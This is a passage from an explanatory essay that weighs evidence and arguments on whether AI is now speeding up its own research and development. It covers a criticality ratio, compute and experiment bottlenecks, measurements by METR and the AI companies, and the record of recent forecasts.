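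*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares runaway AI improvement to the spread of an epidemic. It uses a ratio of how much each gain in AI boosts later research to how quickly further research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of models to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. The ratio can start above 1 and then fall below it, which would produce a burst of progress that ends. A company can also progress quickly with a ratio below 1 by hiring people and buying chips, so fast progress alone does not show that AI improvement is sustaining itself.

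Measuring one company may not be enough either. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies produces 0.7 units at the same company in the next generation and 0.4 units at its rival through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but if both start with one unit, each has 1.1 in the next generation.

### Experiments, training runs and people

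Thorstad's second objection is that some part of the process may not speed up. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments, researchers who think infinitely fast can only double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would not have enough chips to test all their ideas.

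Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. The gain is limited unless AI improves every expensive part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Even if AI made that process free, the total would still be $50 million. The main attempt to measure how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments was inconclusive.

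Training time sets another limit. In Burtsev's model, if an improvement takes six months to reach the next generation of models and the ratio is 1.5, the extra progress can't double in less than about ten months, however many researchers are working. That would still be very fast by the standards of most industries.

Thorstad also points out that enormous increases in computing have often brought only steady improvements in performance, for example at chess. Similarly, doubling the computing used to train a model adds only about 4.5 points on the Epoch index. But the practical value of a point varies. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for researchers' productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, models that hardly any of them could use in their work.

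Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney raised a different objection in August 2026, arguing that today's models do not improve themselves, because they do not change their own weights and people start each training run. This argument works well against executives who say the singularity has arrived, but less well against Good, whose machine designs a successor and need not alter itself. A company's models could write the code, choose the experiments and design the next model while their own weights stayed fixed and a person still started each training run. That person could also decide not to start one, which is one reason the loop could stay slower than the mathematics allows.

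### Whether the loop has started

The best evidence so far comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and employs two of the nine economists behind the calculation above. From August to October 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

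The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The published models alone are less convincing evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that a single jump, with Claude Mythos, could explain their scores without any lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

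The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that faster growth in training computing did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though this figure is very uncertain. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

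There is good reason for caution, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal, saying the details could help others go faster. In the statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

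In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The company's progress has only doubled, so if the answers were anywhere near right, something other than the speed of individual work must be limiting the company. This is roughly what one would expect from Thorstad's second objection.

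OpenAI reports that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, but not how much faster the researchers make discoveries as a result.

On 22 November OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. In the usual units, this means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. METR calculated from the record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it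 did from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

OpenAI attributes the sevenfold change mostly to long-term research and spending on computing, and less to automation. It adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

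Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan pointed out that GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). The difference came from training after pretraining. A fast fall in loss may therefore follow several years in which companies made most of their progress in ways that loss didn't measure.

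Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI was writing most of the code in its products, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He meant that AI was helping to build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than runaway improvement. Both statements could be true if AI's help was making up for other improvements becoming harder to find.

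Tests of AI working alone have had less impressive results than those from the companies. In July METR gave six models the task of speeding up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1 per cent gain cost people roughly $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. With budgets of up to $10,000 a run, the best two models gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and above $3,300 all six were worse value than people. But volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements, and these models came before GPT-6.

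A speed-up can also have an ordinary cause, such as a new training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures, beginning at about the time companies introduced models trained to reason step by step before answering. That training method could have raised the pace whether or not AI helped to invent it. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic started later, so the change to reasoning models is a less natural explanation for it.

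### The record of recent forecasts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. On 24 October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd published *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of 18 months of AI forecasts. In his review, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

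Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but it scored 94 per cent by September.

Forecasts about the feedback loop show the same tendency. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, forecasters estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow. This measure combines the size of training runs with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Scores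 on the Epoch index rise by roughly the same amount each time effective compute doubles, so METR's later finding suggests that the growth rate at Anthropic had nearly doubled after little more than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam reaches a different conclusion by looking at real work. He considers forecasts based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. These forecasts include *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superhuman AI. According to OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

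Naam and Todd can both be right, because a test whose answers a computer can check leaves out much of what makes real research difficult. Todd's review is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that progress will be slow. It is much weaker evidence that *r* is above 1, since most of the forecasts were about models' abilities or revenue, and a forecaster could be wrong about both but still be right that the feedback will fade.

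### Where ignorance of the brain comes in

No step in using AI to improve AI requires anyone to explain the brain. A human researcher can test an idea for a better training method on a small model and see whether the error falls, and an automated researcher can do the same. Progress depends on how many good ideas remain, how well AI can find them, and how many chips are available to test them.

The brain shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible. A child learns a language from far fewer words than a large language model needs, and with far less energy. This makes it less likely that *r* will soon fall because software is close to its limits. But nobody knows how the brain does this, so nobody can say how much of that efficiency a program on ordinary chips could achieve.

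Ignorance of the brain could matter more if AI improves only in certain ways. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might quickly get better at mathematics, programming and making its own training cheaper, but not at judging which research is worth doing or learning efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. If the missing abilities had to come from neuroscience, the loop would have to wait for experiments on living brains. Training a monkey for one can take months, and better software cannot make the monkey learn much faster. The complexity brake would then apply in its original form. But nobody has shown that these abilities must come from neuroscience, and Cunningham and colleagues also describe the possibility that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores discovers a more efficient way to learn.
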